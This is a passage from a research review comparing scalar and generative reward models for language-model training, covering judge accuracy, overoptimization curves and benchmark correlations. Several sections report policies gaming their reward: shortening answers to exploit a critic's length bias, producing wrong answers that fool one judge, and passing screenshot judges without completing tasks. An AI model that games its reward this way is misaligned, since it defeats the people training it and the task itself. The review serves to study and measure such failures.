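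*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) measured ranking accuracy directly. The study trained Qwen3-1.7B for 100 GRPO steps on competition math problems and checked all 25,600 answers from each run against the key. With a 27B direct-answer judge as the reward, the judge's AUC over the whole run was 0.943, and the policy's accuracy on held-out problems rose from 72.2% to 75.5%. The judge's average score stayed 9 to 13 points below the policy's true accuracy, so it did not become more lenient overall. The judge was about 16 times the size of the policy, almost the same ratio as between Wang's Qwen2.5-7B judge and 0.5B policy. Size relative to the policy therefore can't explain why the 27B judge stayed so much more accurate. The 27B judge was also more accurate to begin with, and its run was shorter and included a small KL penalty.

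The other reward used the same 27B network but replaced its output layer with a trained one that computes a probability for each named option from the last hidden state. With two options, this is close to a scalar model in structure. Its AUC was 0.956, and it also did better when only one of eight answers was correct, ranking that answer first 59.3% of the time against 52.3% for the direct-answer judge. These are small differences between single runs, and each reward scored only the answers from its own run. The new output layer had also been trained in general decision-making, unlike the ordinary one, so the advantage may come from the training rather than the format. FuturixAI, the company that built the new layer, ran the study.

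AUC computed over a whole run can miss a decline during the run, and the average score can stay steady if wrong answers gain as much as right ones lose. In a second experiment, which comes closer to measuring drift, Agnihotri and Kapoor trained the policy for 50 steps on 1,758 problems that it mostly failed at the start. The reward with the new output layer was overconfident on these problems, with an average score of 0.28 when 17% of answers were correct. But the share of wrong answers that it classified as correct stayed at 9% to 10% throughout. The overconfidence came from a mismatch between the calibration data and the training problems, and reinforcement learning didn't visibly make it worse.

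Li, Li and colleagues (2026) report a related result for a conventional scalar model in *Unlocking the Critic*. They froze the critic from a PPO run on math problems at step 800, after it had learned to predict whether answers were correct. Its AUC was 0.94 on answers from the policy at steps 100 to 200 and 0.96 on answers from steps 700 to 800. However, the critic had learned from that same run, and the policy had trained on true labels, so training had not selected for answers that fool the critic.

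When a policy was trained on the critic's raw score, it stopped reasoning. Among answers to the same problem with the same outcome, the critic gave longer ones lower scores (a correlation of −0.43), and the policy exploited this by writing shorter answers. When Li and colleagues corrected the score for length and converted it to 0 or 1, the policy matched one trained on true labels.

### Computer tasks and rubrics

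In *SeekJudge*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained policies that operate a computer by clicking and typing. A judge decides from screenshots whether the policy completed its task. The benchmark's rule-based check also graded every attempt during training. The table shows how the pass rates from the judge and the check changed over 75 steps with Qwen3-VL-8B as the policy, averaged over three groups of tasks.

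| Reward | Rise in judge's pass rate | Rise in rule-based pass rate | Unconfirmed rise | Success on test tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeekJudge | 13.7 points | 9.5 points | 4.2 points | 31.6% |
| CUAJudge | 30.1 points | 5.1 points | 25.0 points | 25.1% |
| OS-Themis | 7.9 points | 5.0 points | 2.9 points | 25.6% |
| Rule-based check | – | 16.0 points | 0 | 30.2% |

All three judges are generative. SeekJudge generates a description of each step and questions about individual screenshots before it scores the attempt, so it is a reasoning judge in a broad sense. But the judges also differ in training and in how fine-grained their scores are, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning.

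The two pass rates also give a minimum for the share of attempts that passed the judge but failed the rule. The judge's pass rate minus the rule's equals the share of attempts that only the judge accepts minus the share that only the rule accepts. For CUAJudge, this difference went from −7.4 to +17.7 points, so by the end at least 17.7% of all attempts passed the judge and failed the rule.

OS-Themis had the smallest unconfirmed rise, but this stability did not make it a good reward. The policy trained with it did hardly better on the test tasks than the one trained with CUAJudge. OS-Themis's pass rate was 16.9 points below the rule's at the start and still 13.9 points below at the end, so it rejected many attempts that the rule accepted.

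Rule-based checks make mistakes too. Wan and colleagues had a person review 71 cases in which a different judge and a rule disagreed. The reviewer, who didn't know which verdict came from which, sided with the judge in 48, so some of SeekJudge's 4.2 unconfirmed points could be real successes.

When no rule exists, researchers can compare the judge with stronger judges. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) does this for medical and science questions. Each prompt had a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria that a judge marked as met. The judge was a reasoning judge in that it wrote an explanation before each verdict, though a short one. One run in each field used GPT-4o-mini as the judge and another used the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus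 4.6 provided the reference verdicts.

On the starting policy's medical answers, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of criteria and GPT-OSS-120B on 92.1%. Both models wrongly accepted criteria more often than they wrongly rejected them. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on verifier errors, describes this as the usual pattern for rubric judges.

Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues calculated what share of the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met were rejected by all three panel members. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% on medical questions and between 19% and 28% on science questions, with no upward trend. The rise under GPT-4o-mini was nearly the same for 14B and 32B policies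 as for the main 7B policy.

This share can rise even if the judge makes no more mistakes than before. For example, if the policy meets 300 new criteria between two checkpoints and the judge wrongly credits another 200, 40% of the new credits are wrong. If the policy later meets only 100 new criteria between checkpoints and the judge still wrongly credits 200, the share rises to 67%. The panel's scores leveled off in the GPT-4o-mini runs, so slower progress probably explains part of the increase.

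Separate evidence suggests that the weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, harmed the policy. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B kept its gain. Each configuration had only one run.

The panel is less useful for judging GPT-OSS-120B. On medical answers that human experts labelled, GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2 on a measure of agreement with the experts (macro-F1, out of 100), and the panel members scored between 79.7 and 80.9, so there is little reason to assume that the panel is right when the two disagree.

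### When the responses become closer in quality

As in the earlier example of easy and hard pairs, accuracy can fall simply because the policy's responses become more alike. Suppose that a reward model's score difference for two responses equals their true difference in quality, d, plus a normally distributed error with standard deviation s. Its accuracy is then

accuracy = Φ(d / s)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If s = 1, a true gap of 1 gives an accuracy of 84% and a gap of 0.25 gives 60%. The reward model's errors are as large as they were before, but a smaller error is now enough to reverse the ranking.

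The formula depends only on the ratio of d to s, so an error four times larger has the same effect on accuracy as a gap four times smaller. If the policy also finds a bias, b, that favours the worse response, accuracy becomes Φ((d − b) / s). The last column of the table shows the average quality lost by trusting the reward model's choice, calculated as the share of wrong rankings times the true gap.

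| Situation | True gap | Error (standard deviation) | Bias | Accuracy | Average quality lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 1 | 1 | 0 | 84% | 0.16 |
| Responses become more alike | 0.25 | 1 | 0 | 60% | 0.10 |
| Errors become larger | 1 | 4 | 0 | 60% | 0.40 |
| Policy exploits a bias | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 60% | 0.40 |

The same fall in accuracy can therefore mean that the reward model's mistakes matter less or that they matter much more. Only a bias can push accuracy below 50%, as a bias of 1.5 in the last row would by lowering it to 31%. Accuracy well below 50% would be clear evidence of exploitation, but a fall from 84% to 60% is not.

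Right-or-wrong labels, like those in Wang's study, avoid only part of this problem. A wrong answer can be nonsense or contain a single slip, and the false-positive rate will rise if training removes the nonsense first. Wang's figures suggest that the policy also began producing new wrong answers that the judge accepted. With the Qwen2.5-7B judge, the 0.5B policy got 77 of every 100 sampled answers wrong at the start, and the judge accepted about 12 of them. At its most accurate, the policy got 53 wrong, and at the later false-positive rate the judge would have accepted about 25. Removing obvious mistakes couldn't have doubled the number of wrong answers accepted. A change in which problems the policy got wrong doesn't explain the result either, because Wang found similar fooled fractions on 324 problems that both policies had always failed before training.

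These checks don't show whether the new wrong answers would fool other judges or only the one that supplied the reward. Wang tested this by giving answers that had fooled the Qwen judges to Llama-3.2-3B, which was not used in those runs. Its starting AUC was close to that of Qwen2.5-1.5B. On the answers that had fooled Qwen2.5-1.5B, Llama's fooled fraction was 0.05 for one policy, meaning it accepted them about as often as ordinary wrong answers, and −0.18 for the other, meaning it accepted them less often. The policies had apparently found errors specific to that Qwen judge. On answers that had fooled the two larger Qwen judges, Llama's fooled fraction ranged from 0.07 to 0.36, although some of these answers were correct and the checker had misread them.

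### A design that would separate the causes

With a gold evaluator that gives graded scores, researchers could compare pairs of responses from early and late in training that have the same true gap in quality. If the reward model ranks pairs with a gap of 1 correctly 84% of the time at both points, its overall decline comes from the responses becoming more alike. If it ranks the late pairs correctly only 60% of the time, its errors have grown or the policy has learned to exploit a bias in it. The gold evaluator would have to be reliable, especially on close pairs, where it is most likely to make mistakes.

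A comparable reward model that was not used to train the policy should also judge the same pairs. If both models become less accurate by the same amount, the late responses are harder to judge in general. If only the model used in training becomes less accurate, the policy has exploited errors particular to that model. A policy trained on the gold reward would be another control, because its outputs change without any pressure to exploit the reward model's errors. Wang recorded a judge's scores during the gold-reward runs, so some of the data may already exist.

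No study appears to have tracked how accurately scalar and generative reward models rank the same policy's outputs as training proceeds. Agnihotri and Kapoor come closest, but they tested an ordinary scalar reward model only on fixed data, where its AUC was 0.708 and the direct-answer judge's was 0.709. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) follows policies trained on direct-answer and reasoning judges but has no verified figures for agreement on individual verdicts. A direct comparison would need a scalar model, a direct-answer judge and a reasoning judge built from the same pretrained network. Researchers would train one policy on each, then score every policy's saved outputs with all three models.

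## What do overoptimization curves show for scalar reward models?

Most of the evidence on how well scalar reward models stay accurate during training comes from gold-score curves. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) introduced the experimental design behind these curves in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, and other researchers have since applied it to direct-answer and reasoning judges.

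### The gold-and-proxy design

Because human labels were too expensive, Gao and colleagues used a scalar reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold evaluator. In each pair of responses to the same prompt, the one it scored higher counted as preferred. They then trained scalar proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 90,000 of these comparisons. They optimized against each proxy using PPO or best-of-n sampling and scored the results with the gold evaluator. A gold score of 0 equals the starting policy's average, and a score of 1 is one standard deviation above it.

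One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A 12-million-parameter proxy selected "A sponge" from 10 responses, a response about a tornado from 100, and one about a pothole from 30,000. The proxy score rose from 0.23 for the sponge to 0.90 for the tornado, while the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34. The gold evaluator makes mistakes too, since it gave the pothole response 0.55, a higher score than it gave "A sponge". Results for single prompts are erratic, and the smooth curves appear only in averages over many prompts.

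### Where the curves peak

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the starting policy. Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fit the gold score:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b·log d)

The coefficients *a* and *b* depend on the reward model and differ between the two methods. Roughly, *a* determines how fast the gold score rises at first, and *b* how strongly the curve bends down.

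Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is a − 2b·d, so the peak is at d = a/(2b) and its height is a²/(4b). For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b − b·log d, so the peak is at d = e^(a/b − 1) and its height is b·e^(a/b − 1).

The table works through three cases with invented coefficients.

| KL divergence | d | Best-of-n, a = 1, b = 0.25 | Reinforcement learning, a = 1, b = 0.5 | Reinforcement learning, a = 1, b = 0.4 |
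|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.00 | 1.31 | 1.45 |
| 16 | 4 | 0 | 1.23 | 1.78 |
| 36 | 6 | – | 0.62 | 1.70 |
| 100 | 10 | – | −1.51 | 0.79 |

With b = 0.5, the reinforcement learning curve peaks at a KL divergence of 7.4 with a gold score of 1.36. Lowering b to 0.4 moves the peak to a KL divergence of 20.1 and raises the peak gold score to 1.79. A small change in b therefore greatly affects how long training remains useful.

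The best-of-n curve peaks at a KL divergence of 4. The divergence for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, so reaching the peak takes about 147 responses per prompt. The score returns to its starting value at a divergence of 16, which would take about 24 million responses per prompt. Most best-of-n experiments stop long before that, so a curve that hasn't turned down may be too short to show the decline.

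Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it up to n = 60,000, where it still predicted the gold score well. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it probably doesn't hold at the start of training.

KL divergence is also a poor scale for comparing PPO with best-of-n. PPO moves much further from the starting policy for the same improvement, partly because some of its changes have nothing to do with the reward. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score instead, the two methods looked more alike, although PPO reached a higher peak gold score.

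### Reward model size, data and policy size

Larger proxy reward models gave higher gold scores. In the PPO runs, as reward model size increased, the coefficient a stayed nearly constant and b fell steadily (last two columns of the table). For best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly with size.

More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, proxy reward models of every size were barely better than chance, which gives a validation loss of 0.693. Repeating the same data made little difference. Average validation loss was 0.686 after one pass through 2,000 comparisons and 0.684 after four passes, compared with 0.655 after one pass through 8,000 different comparisons.

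The 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimization than the 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started from a higher gold score. Both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, so the larger policy didn't seem to find the proxy's errors sooner. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same for both. This is weak evidence that policy size doesn't affect overoptimization, since it covers only two sizes.

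Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) reproduced the general pattern with open models in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, the scalar proxies had 7 million to 1.3 billion, and the gold evaluator had 7 billion. In some experiments, they reversed 25% of the preference labels to imitate disagreement between people. Without this noise, overoptimization was hard to observe in best-of-n sampling, even with 12,500 responses per prompt.

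Coste and colleagues trained five proxy reward models that differed only in their random seed. The one with the highest validation loss did not overoptimize under best-of-n, while others with lower losses did. Gao and colleagues had suggested that proxies with equal validation loss would be equally robust, but found only weak support for this. Comparing scalar and generative reward models therefore requires more than one curve for each design, since a difference between two single curves could come from the seed.

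### The KL penalty

Gao and colleagues ran most of their PPO experiments without a KL penalty. When they added one, the proxy score at a given KL divergence rose, but the gold score stayed the same. A stronger penalty only made the policy stop at a lower divergence, much as ending training early would. They warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

In the noisy-label experiments of Coste and colleagues, a penalty coefficient of 0.2 eliminated overoptimization of single proxies but considerably reduced the final gold score. This would be expected if the penalty mainly limits how far the policy moves, since a strong penalty can then prevent the gold score from declining but also keep it from reaching its peak.

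### Can noise in the proxy explain the decline?

Suppose the proxy score equals the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and noise are both normally distributed. Selecting responses with high proxy scores then selects partly for quality and partly for positive noise. If gold scores and noise have the same variance, a response whose proxy score is 2 points above average has an expected gold score 1 point above average, and a response 4 points above average on the proxy has an expected gold score 2 points above average. The improvement in gold score is smaller than the proxy score suggests, but the expected gold score keeps rising as the proxy score rises.

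Gao and colleagues conclude that something else must cause the decline. They mainly blame responses unlike those in the proxy's training data, where proxy and gold scores are less closely related. This explanation fits the misspecification argument, but they inferred it from the curves and did not measure the proxy's accuracy on the later responses.

Errors present from the start could also cause a decline if they are rare and large. Suppose 1 response in 1,000 is nonsense, and the proxy scores nonsense above everything else but ranks all other pairs correctly. Its accuracy on random pairs is 99.8%. The response it scores highest is nonsense 1% of the time when chosen from 10 responses, and 63% of the time when chosen from 1,000.

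Best-of-n never updates the policy, so the proxy's accuracy on random pairs from that policy is the same at n = 10 and n = 1,000. Increasing n changes which responses are selected, and these reveal errors that random pairs almost never contain. A falling best-of-n curve is therefore not evidence that the proxy's accuracy has drifted. In reinforcement learning, the policy would learn to produce more of the nonsense that the proxy scores highly, which could change the proxy's accuracy on the policy's outputs.

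### How much optimization the preference data can support

The 2022 formulas don't specify how a and b depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive a limit on the improvement that a given dataset can support:

gain ≤ σ·√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the standard deviation of the gold rewards, K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt.

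The formula comes from a selection problem. If gold rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the best of n draws is about σ·√(2·log n) above the average. A KL budget of K allows selection from roughly e^K responses. But M comparisons give information about at most 2M responses, and only a share p of those are relevant to the prompt. The lower of these two limits determines the possible gain.

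For example, if σ and p are both 1, 600 comparisons limit the gain to 3.8 standard deviations and 300,000 limit it to 5.2. Five hundred times as much data raises the limit by only 37%. If K is 5, the gain can't exceed 3.2 with either amount of data. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend that the KL budget grow in line with log(pM).

Their theory predicts that gold reward will plateau rather than decline. The proofs that the limit is achievable use a proxy that scores each response by its expected gold reward given the comparisons. Optimizing such a proxy harder can't lower the expected gold reward. A decline requires a proxy that uses its data less well, as a trained network may.

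Aouad and colleagues tested scalar proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters against a 70-billion-parameter gold evaluator. They sampled 8,192 responses to each of 128 test prompts and recorded the highest average gold score that each proxy reached using best-of-n and exponential tilting. Neither method trains a policy. Exponential tilting gives high-scoring responses more weight, which approximates the ideal result of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

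As the number of comparisons, M, rose from 600 to 300,000, the peak gold score grew almost linearly with √log M. This form explained 95% to 99% of the variation in all ten combinations of proxy size, label noise and method. For the smallest proxies, log M fitted about equally well, so the exact formula is uncertain, but the data clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M. The experiments didn't test whether the same law holds when reinforcement learning changes the policy.

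### PPO curves for four base models

In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained policies from four base models on a dataset of conversations. They built each policy's scalar reward model from the same base model as the policy. The gold score was the policy's win rate against the starting policy, judged by GPT-5-nano rather than a gold reward model. The table describes the PPO runs that used the reward model's raw score. One step is one training example, and the run lengths are approximate.

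| Base model | Policy learning rate | Run length | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 6 × 10⁻⁷ | 21,500 steps | Win rate declined gradually after about 10,000 steps |
| Gemma2-9B | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 4,300 steps | Overoptimization from 1,500 to 2,500 steps, then collapse |
| Llama3.1-8B | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 4,300 steps | Overoptimization from about 1,600 to 2,500 steps, then collapse |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 4,300 steps | Win rate rose gradually, with no evident decline |

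Qwen3-4B-Base's run may have been too short to show overoptimization, since it ended after fewer than half the steps that Gemma2-2B took to start declining. The comparison with Llama3.1-8B is more informative because both runs had the same learning rate and length. But the two runs used different reward models as well as different policies, so either could explain the difference in results. Fu and colleagues suspect that Qwen's earlier training in reasoning made it more stable, but they did not test this.

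Results also differed by algorithm. With GRPO, Gemma2-2B remained stable, while Llama3.1-8B's win rate fell from about 0.68 to 0.52. With advantage actor-critic (A2C), a simpler relative of PPO, Gemma2-2B collapsed and Llama3.1-8B showed no clear decline. Learning rates also differed between algorithms, so these runs can't isolate the algorithm's effect, but they make it hard to treat the number of steps before a decline as a property of the reward model.

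The collapses also differ from overoptimization. In the Gemma2-9B run, the proxy score first rose while the win rate fell, and then both fell together. Once the proxy score was falling, the policy was no longer successfully exploiting the proxy. Fu and colleagues attribute the instability to very large rewards, which make it harder for the critic to predict the reward. A gold-score curve alone would not show which of these two failures had occurred.

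A separate experiment with Gemma2-2B used the Bradley-Terry formula to convert the reward model's scores into predicted win rates against a reference response. These predictions tracked the win rates judged by DeepSeek-V3 up to about 0.8, but less closely above that. The reward model's highest scores were therefore its least reliable, which a plot of average scores over time would not show directly.

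### How to read an overoptimization curve

A falling gold score means the policy's updates are making its responses worse on average, but it does not measure how often the reward model misjudges them.

Best-of-n sampling with n = 2 is a simple example. Compared with keeping one of the two responses at random, a correct ranking gains half the gap in gold score between the responses, and a wrong ranking loses half the gap. The expected change is therefore

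½ × (share correct × average gap when correct − share wrong × average gap when wrong)

| Pairs ranked correctly | Average gap when correct | Average gap when wrong | Change in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 1 | +0.40 |
| 60% | 1 | 1 | +0.10 |
| 40% | 1 | 0.5 | +0.05 |
| 80% | 0.1 | 1 | −0.06 |

Accuracy can fall from 90% to 60% while selection still improves the responses. If all gaps are equal, selection becomes harmful only when accuracy drops below 50%. By the time a gold-score curve peaks, the reward model may therefore have lost most of its ability to rank the policy's responses. In the last row, by contrast, an accurate reward model does harm because its few mistakes are large. PPO and GRPO also respond to the size of the reward differences, so this formula doesn't describe them exactly, but the same problem applies.

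*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) summarizes work by Khalaf and colleagues on selection methods such as best-of-n. With an imperfect proxy, their work shows that the gold score can rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then rise, instead of rising and then falling. A short run might show only part of such a curve.

The same rise and fall can also appear without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained policies with DPO and two similar methods. Win rates, as judged by GPT-4, rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. The 2022 formula for reinforcement learning and a quadratic in d, the form used for best-of-n, fitted these results about equally well. No reward model scored the policy's new outputs during training, so we can't conclude from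 the shape alone that a reward model became less accurate on them.

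## Does accuracy on a fixed benchmark predict how well a reward model trains a policy?

Measuring an overoptimization curve takes a full training run for each reward model. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) needed about 8 minutes to score a typical 8-billion-parameter reward model on their benchmark, while each of their PPO runs took two days on 16 GPUs. Developers therefore have good reason to choose reward models by benchmark accuracy, and much of the case for generative models also depends on benchmark accuracy. But the evidence that it predicts training results comes mostly from scalar models, and is stronger for best-of-n sampling than for reinforcement learning.

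### How the two types compare on benchmarks

In *Generative Reward Models*, Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024) argued early on that generative models generalize better than scalar ones. They trained a scalar model, a direct-answer judge and several reasoning judges from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They tested each one on held-out pairs from its training dataset and on RewardBench. The best reasoning judge wrote several rationales for each training pair, and was then trained with DPO to make the rationales that led to the right verdict more likely and the others less likely.

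After training on UltraFeedback, a dataset of general instructions, all three types ranked 73% to 74% of the held-out pairs correctly. On RewardBench, the reasoning judge scored 81.9%, the direct-answer judge 78.9%, and the scalar model lower than both. The reasoning judge's score came from a majority vote over 32 samples, which added 3.8 points, so with a single sample it would probably have done no better than the direct-answer judge.

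The differences were much larger after training on UltraInteract, a dataset of math, code and logic problems. The scalar model scored about 94% on held-out pairs, ahead of the reasoning judge's 90.2%, so a developer who had only those pairs would have chosen the scalar model. But on RewardBench's reasoning questions, the scalar model did worse than chance, while the direct-answer judge scored 70.8% and the reasoning judge 87.2%.

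Written reasoning didn't guarantee this advantage. Mahan and colleagues also trained a judge to imitate rationales from a model that had already seen the correct verdict. It matched the best judge on held-out pairs but did worse on RewardBench than the untrained Llama model. Another judge, trained only on its own rationales that had led to correct verdicts, barely improved on the untrained model. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* reports a similar result for judging stories, where the same kind of imitation raised accuracy from 60.0% to 60.7%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 83.2%. Reasoning judges in that study beat direct-answer judges at every size, but by varying amounts.

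Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) compared all three types in *RLBFF*, using larger models and related data. They extracted principles such as "clarity" from people's written feedback and trained judges to classify whether a response satisfied a given principle. The reward is the log-probability of "Yes" minus that of "No". They call their one-token judge a scalar model, but it is a direct-answer judge by this report's definition. The table shows percentage scores on three benchmarks.

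| Reward model | Starting model | RM-Bench | RM-Bench, easy pairs | RM-Bench, hard pairs | JudgeBench | PrincipleBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | Llama 70B | 78.5 | 89.2 | 64.2 | 68.9 | 89.5 |
| Direct-answer, "helpfulness" only | Llama 70B | 79.9 | 85.3 | 72.2 | 71.4 | – |
| Direct-answer, many principles | Llama 70B | 83.6 | 85.5 | 80.5 | 76.3 | 91.6 |
| Reasoning, preference data | Nemotron 49B | 82.7 | 91.2 | 71.2 | 75.1 | 82.1 |
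| Reasoning, many principles | Qwen3-32B | 86.2 | 88.9 | 83.4 | 81.4 | 83.8 |

The direct-answer judge with many principles beat the scalar model by 5.1 points on RM-Bench, while the one limited to "helpfulness" beat it by 1.4. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from the principles rather than the output format. At test time, the judge also received a principle suited to each part of the benchmark. When it received "accuracy of information" every time, its JudgeBench score fell from 76.3 to 70.9.

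The effect of reasoning is harder to isolate because the reasoning judges started from different models. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), the source of the scalar model and the 49-billion-parameter judge, first tried to train the reasoning judge from the same Llama model as the scalar one, but succeeded only after switching to a model that already reasoned before answering.

The reasoning judges were also much slower, taking over 10 seconds per task while the other models took under 0.1. Scoring 512,000 responses one at a time would take about 14 hours at 0.1 seconds each and 59 days at 10 seconds. Parallel computing shortens both times by the same factor.

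Reasoning judges did worst on PrincipleBench, which Wang and colleagues built from 487 human-labelled pairs to test qualities such as clarity and lack of repetition. All five reasoning judges scored lower than all four models that gave no reasoning. Wang and colleagues suspect that models trained to reason about math and code give too much weight to correctness.

The more accurate type of model also varies by task on RewardBench 2. Gemini 2.5 Pro, used as a judge, scored 89.8% on math and 80.5% on recognizing responses that stay on topic. Skywork-Reward-V2, a scalar model with 8 billion parameters, scored 77.6% and 98.4% on the same tasks and had the higher overall average.

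Judges' accuracy also depends on the prompt and on the order of the responses. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024), Claude 3.5's accuracy on pairs of correct and incorrect answers was 68% with one prompt and 59% with another. On JudgeBench, an 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge tested by Wang and colleagues scored 77.1% when the better response came first and 65.1% when it came second. A scalar model scores each response alone, so the order can't affect its scores.

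### Correlations with training results

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten scalar models on preference data, each with a different share of the labels reversed. Each model took a turn as the gold evaluator while the other nine served as proxies, which gave 90 combinations. For each one, they measured how much of the possible improvement the proxy delivered:

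share of possible gain = (gold score after training on proxy − starting gold score) / (gold score after training on gold − starting gold score)

If training on the gold evaluator raises the gold score by 2 and training on the proxy raises it by 1.2, the proxy's share of the gain is 0.6. The rank correlation between this share and accuracy on RewardBench was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. Accuracy therefore helped predict training results, but proxies with similar accuracy often gave quite different results. With PPO, the policy trained on the most accurate proxy had an average reciprocal rank of 0.52, about what it would get by always ranking second.

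Wen and colleagues then changed the test pairs to see which ones best predicted the results. They expected responses from the policy's own starting model to help, but these gave a correlation of 0.65 for PPO and only 0.64 for best-of-n. The quality of the responses mattered more than which model produced them. The most predictive pairs contained a high-quality and a middling response for PPO, and a middling and a poor response for best-of-n. They attribute this difference to PPO's stronger optimization, which makes accuracy on good responses more important. The result supports testing reward models on the kinds of responses a policy will produce late in training, which samples from the starting policy may not include.

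The correlation between benchmark accuracy and PPO results kept weakening as Wen and colleagues replaced or reworded more of the test prompts. The correlation with best-of-n results was less sensitive to rewording.

Frick and colleagues used human judgments instead of a gold reward model. They had nine existing reward models each label 8,000 sets of 16 responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then used DPO to train one policy on each model's labels. Users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two anonymous responses, compared the policies in 12,190 votes. A reward model's accuracy on earlier Chatbot Arena votes was the best predictor of how its policy did. Frick and colleagues' benchmark as a whole had a correlation of 0.77 with the voting results, but RewardBench scores had a negative correlation.

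With nine models, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.22 to 0.95. This correlation is also one of the best results among many combinations of metric and category, so a new set of reward models would probably give a lower one. The test prompts and most of the training prompts came from the same website, which may have raised the correlation. Four of the nine policies scored slightly below the untrained Llama model, but the differences were within the margin of error.

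This experiment also can't show whether the reward models stayed accurate as the policy changed, because they never scored the outputs of policies in training. A reward model that would rank early responses well and later ones badly would do no worse in this experiment.

Malik and colleagues tested reward models with both best-of-n sampling and PPO. On most of RewardBench 2's 1,865 prompts, a reward model must pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing gives 25%. Across 113 reward models, the RewardBench 2 score correlated at 0.87 with performance on seven tasks when each model chose among 16 responses. The PPO experiments used 17 reward models, all scalar, to train Tulu 3 8B SFT, a policy that averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before PPO.

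| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-based, prompts like those in PPO | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Tulu-based, trained on reversed labels | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Tulu-based, prompts unlike those in PPO | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Llama-Instruct-based | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

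In the published scores for all 17 reward models, RewardBench 2 accuracy has a correlation of 0.92 with best-of-n performance and 0.72 with PPO performance. Without the three models that were made bad intentionally, the correlations fall to 0.66 for best-of-n and −0.72 for PPO. RewardBench 2 scores distinguished the very bad reward models from the rest, but among the other 14, the highest scorers trained some of the worst policies.

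The reversal comes from the Llama-based models. Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct are two different refinements of the same pretrained model, so even a small difference in origin was associated with much poorer PPO results. Malik and colleagues recommend that developers apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own policy's base model, instead of using the reward model itself. A different benchmark wouldn't have avoided the problem, since scores on four others correlated with RewardBench 2 scores at 0.89 to 0.97 across the 17 models.

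The Llama-based models were also the best of the 17 at choosing among the Tulu policy's responses, so they could evidently rank what the policy wrote before training. Their trouble with PPO must have come from something that best-of-n doesn't test. The reward models may have become less accurate as the policy changed, or the sizes of their rewards may have been unsuitable for PPO. Malik and colleagues tried a second KL penalty and found the same gap, but they didn't measure the reward models' accuracy during training.

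Even the results for the nine well-matched models give little evidence about whether a reward model stays accurate as the policy changes. Malik and colleagues reported the best checkpoint from each set of runs, so a reward model whose policy peaked and then collapsed would look as good as one whose policy kept its gains.

| Study | Reward models | Method | Correlation with benchmark | Generative models included? |
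|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | 10 | Best-of-n | 0.75 | No |
| Wen and colleagues | 10 | PPO | 0.61 | No |
| Frick and colleagues | 9 | DPO | 0.77 | On the benchmark only |
| Malik and colleagues | 113 | Best-of-n | 0.87 | Not broken down by type |
| Malik and colleagues | 17 | PPO | 0.72, or −0.72 without the three bad models | No |

None of these three studies used a generative reward model to train a policy. Their correlations therefore don't show whether a scalar model and a reasoning judge with the same benchmark score would train a policy equally well.

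### Accurate rewards that barely differ

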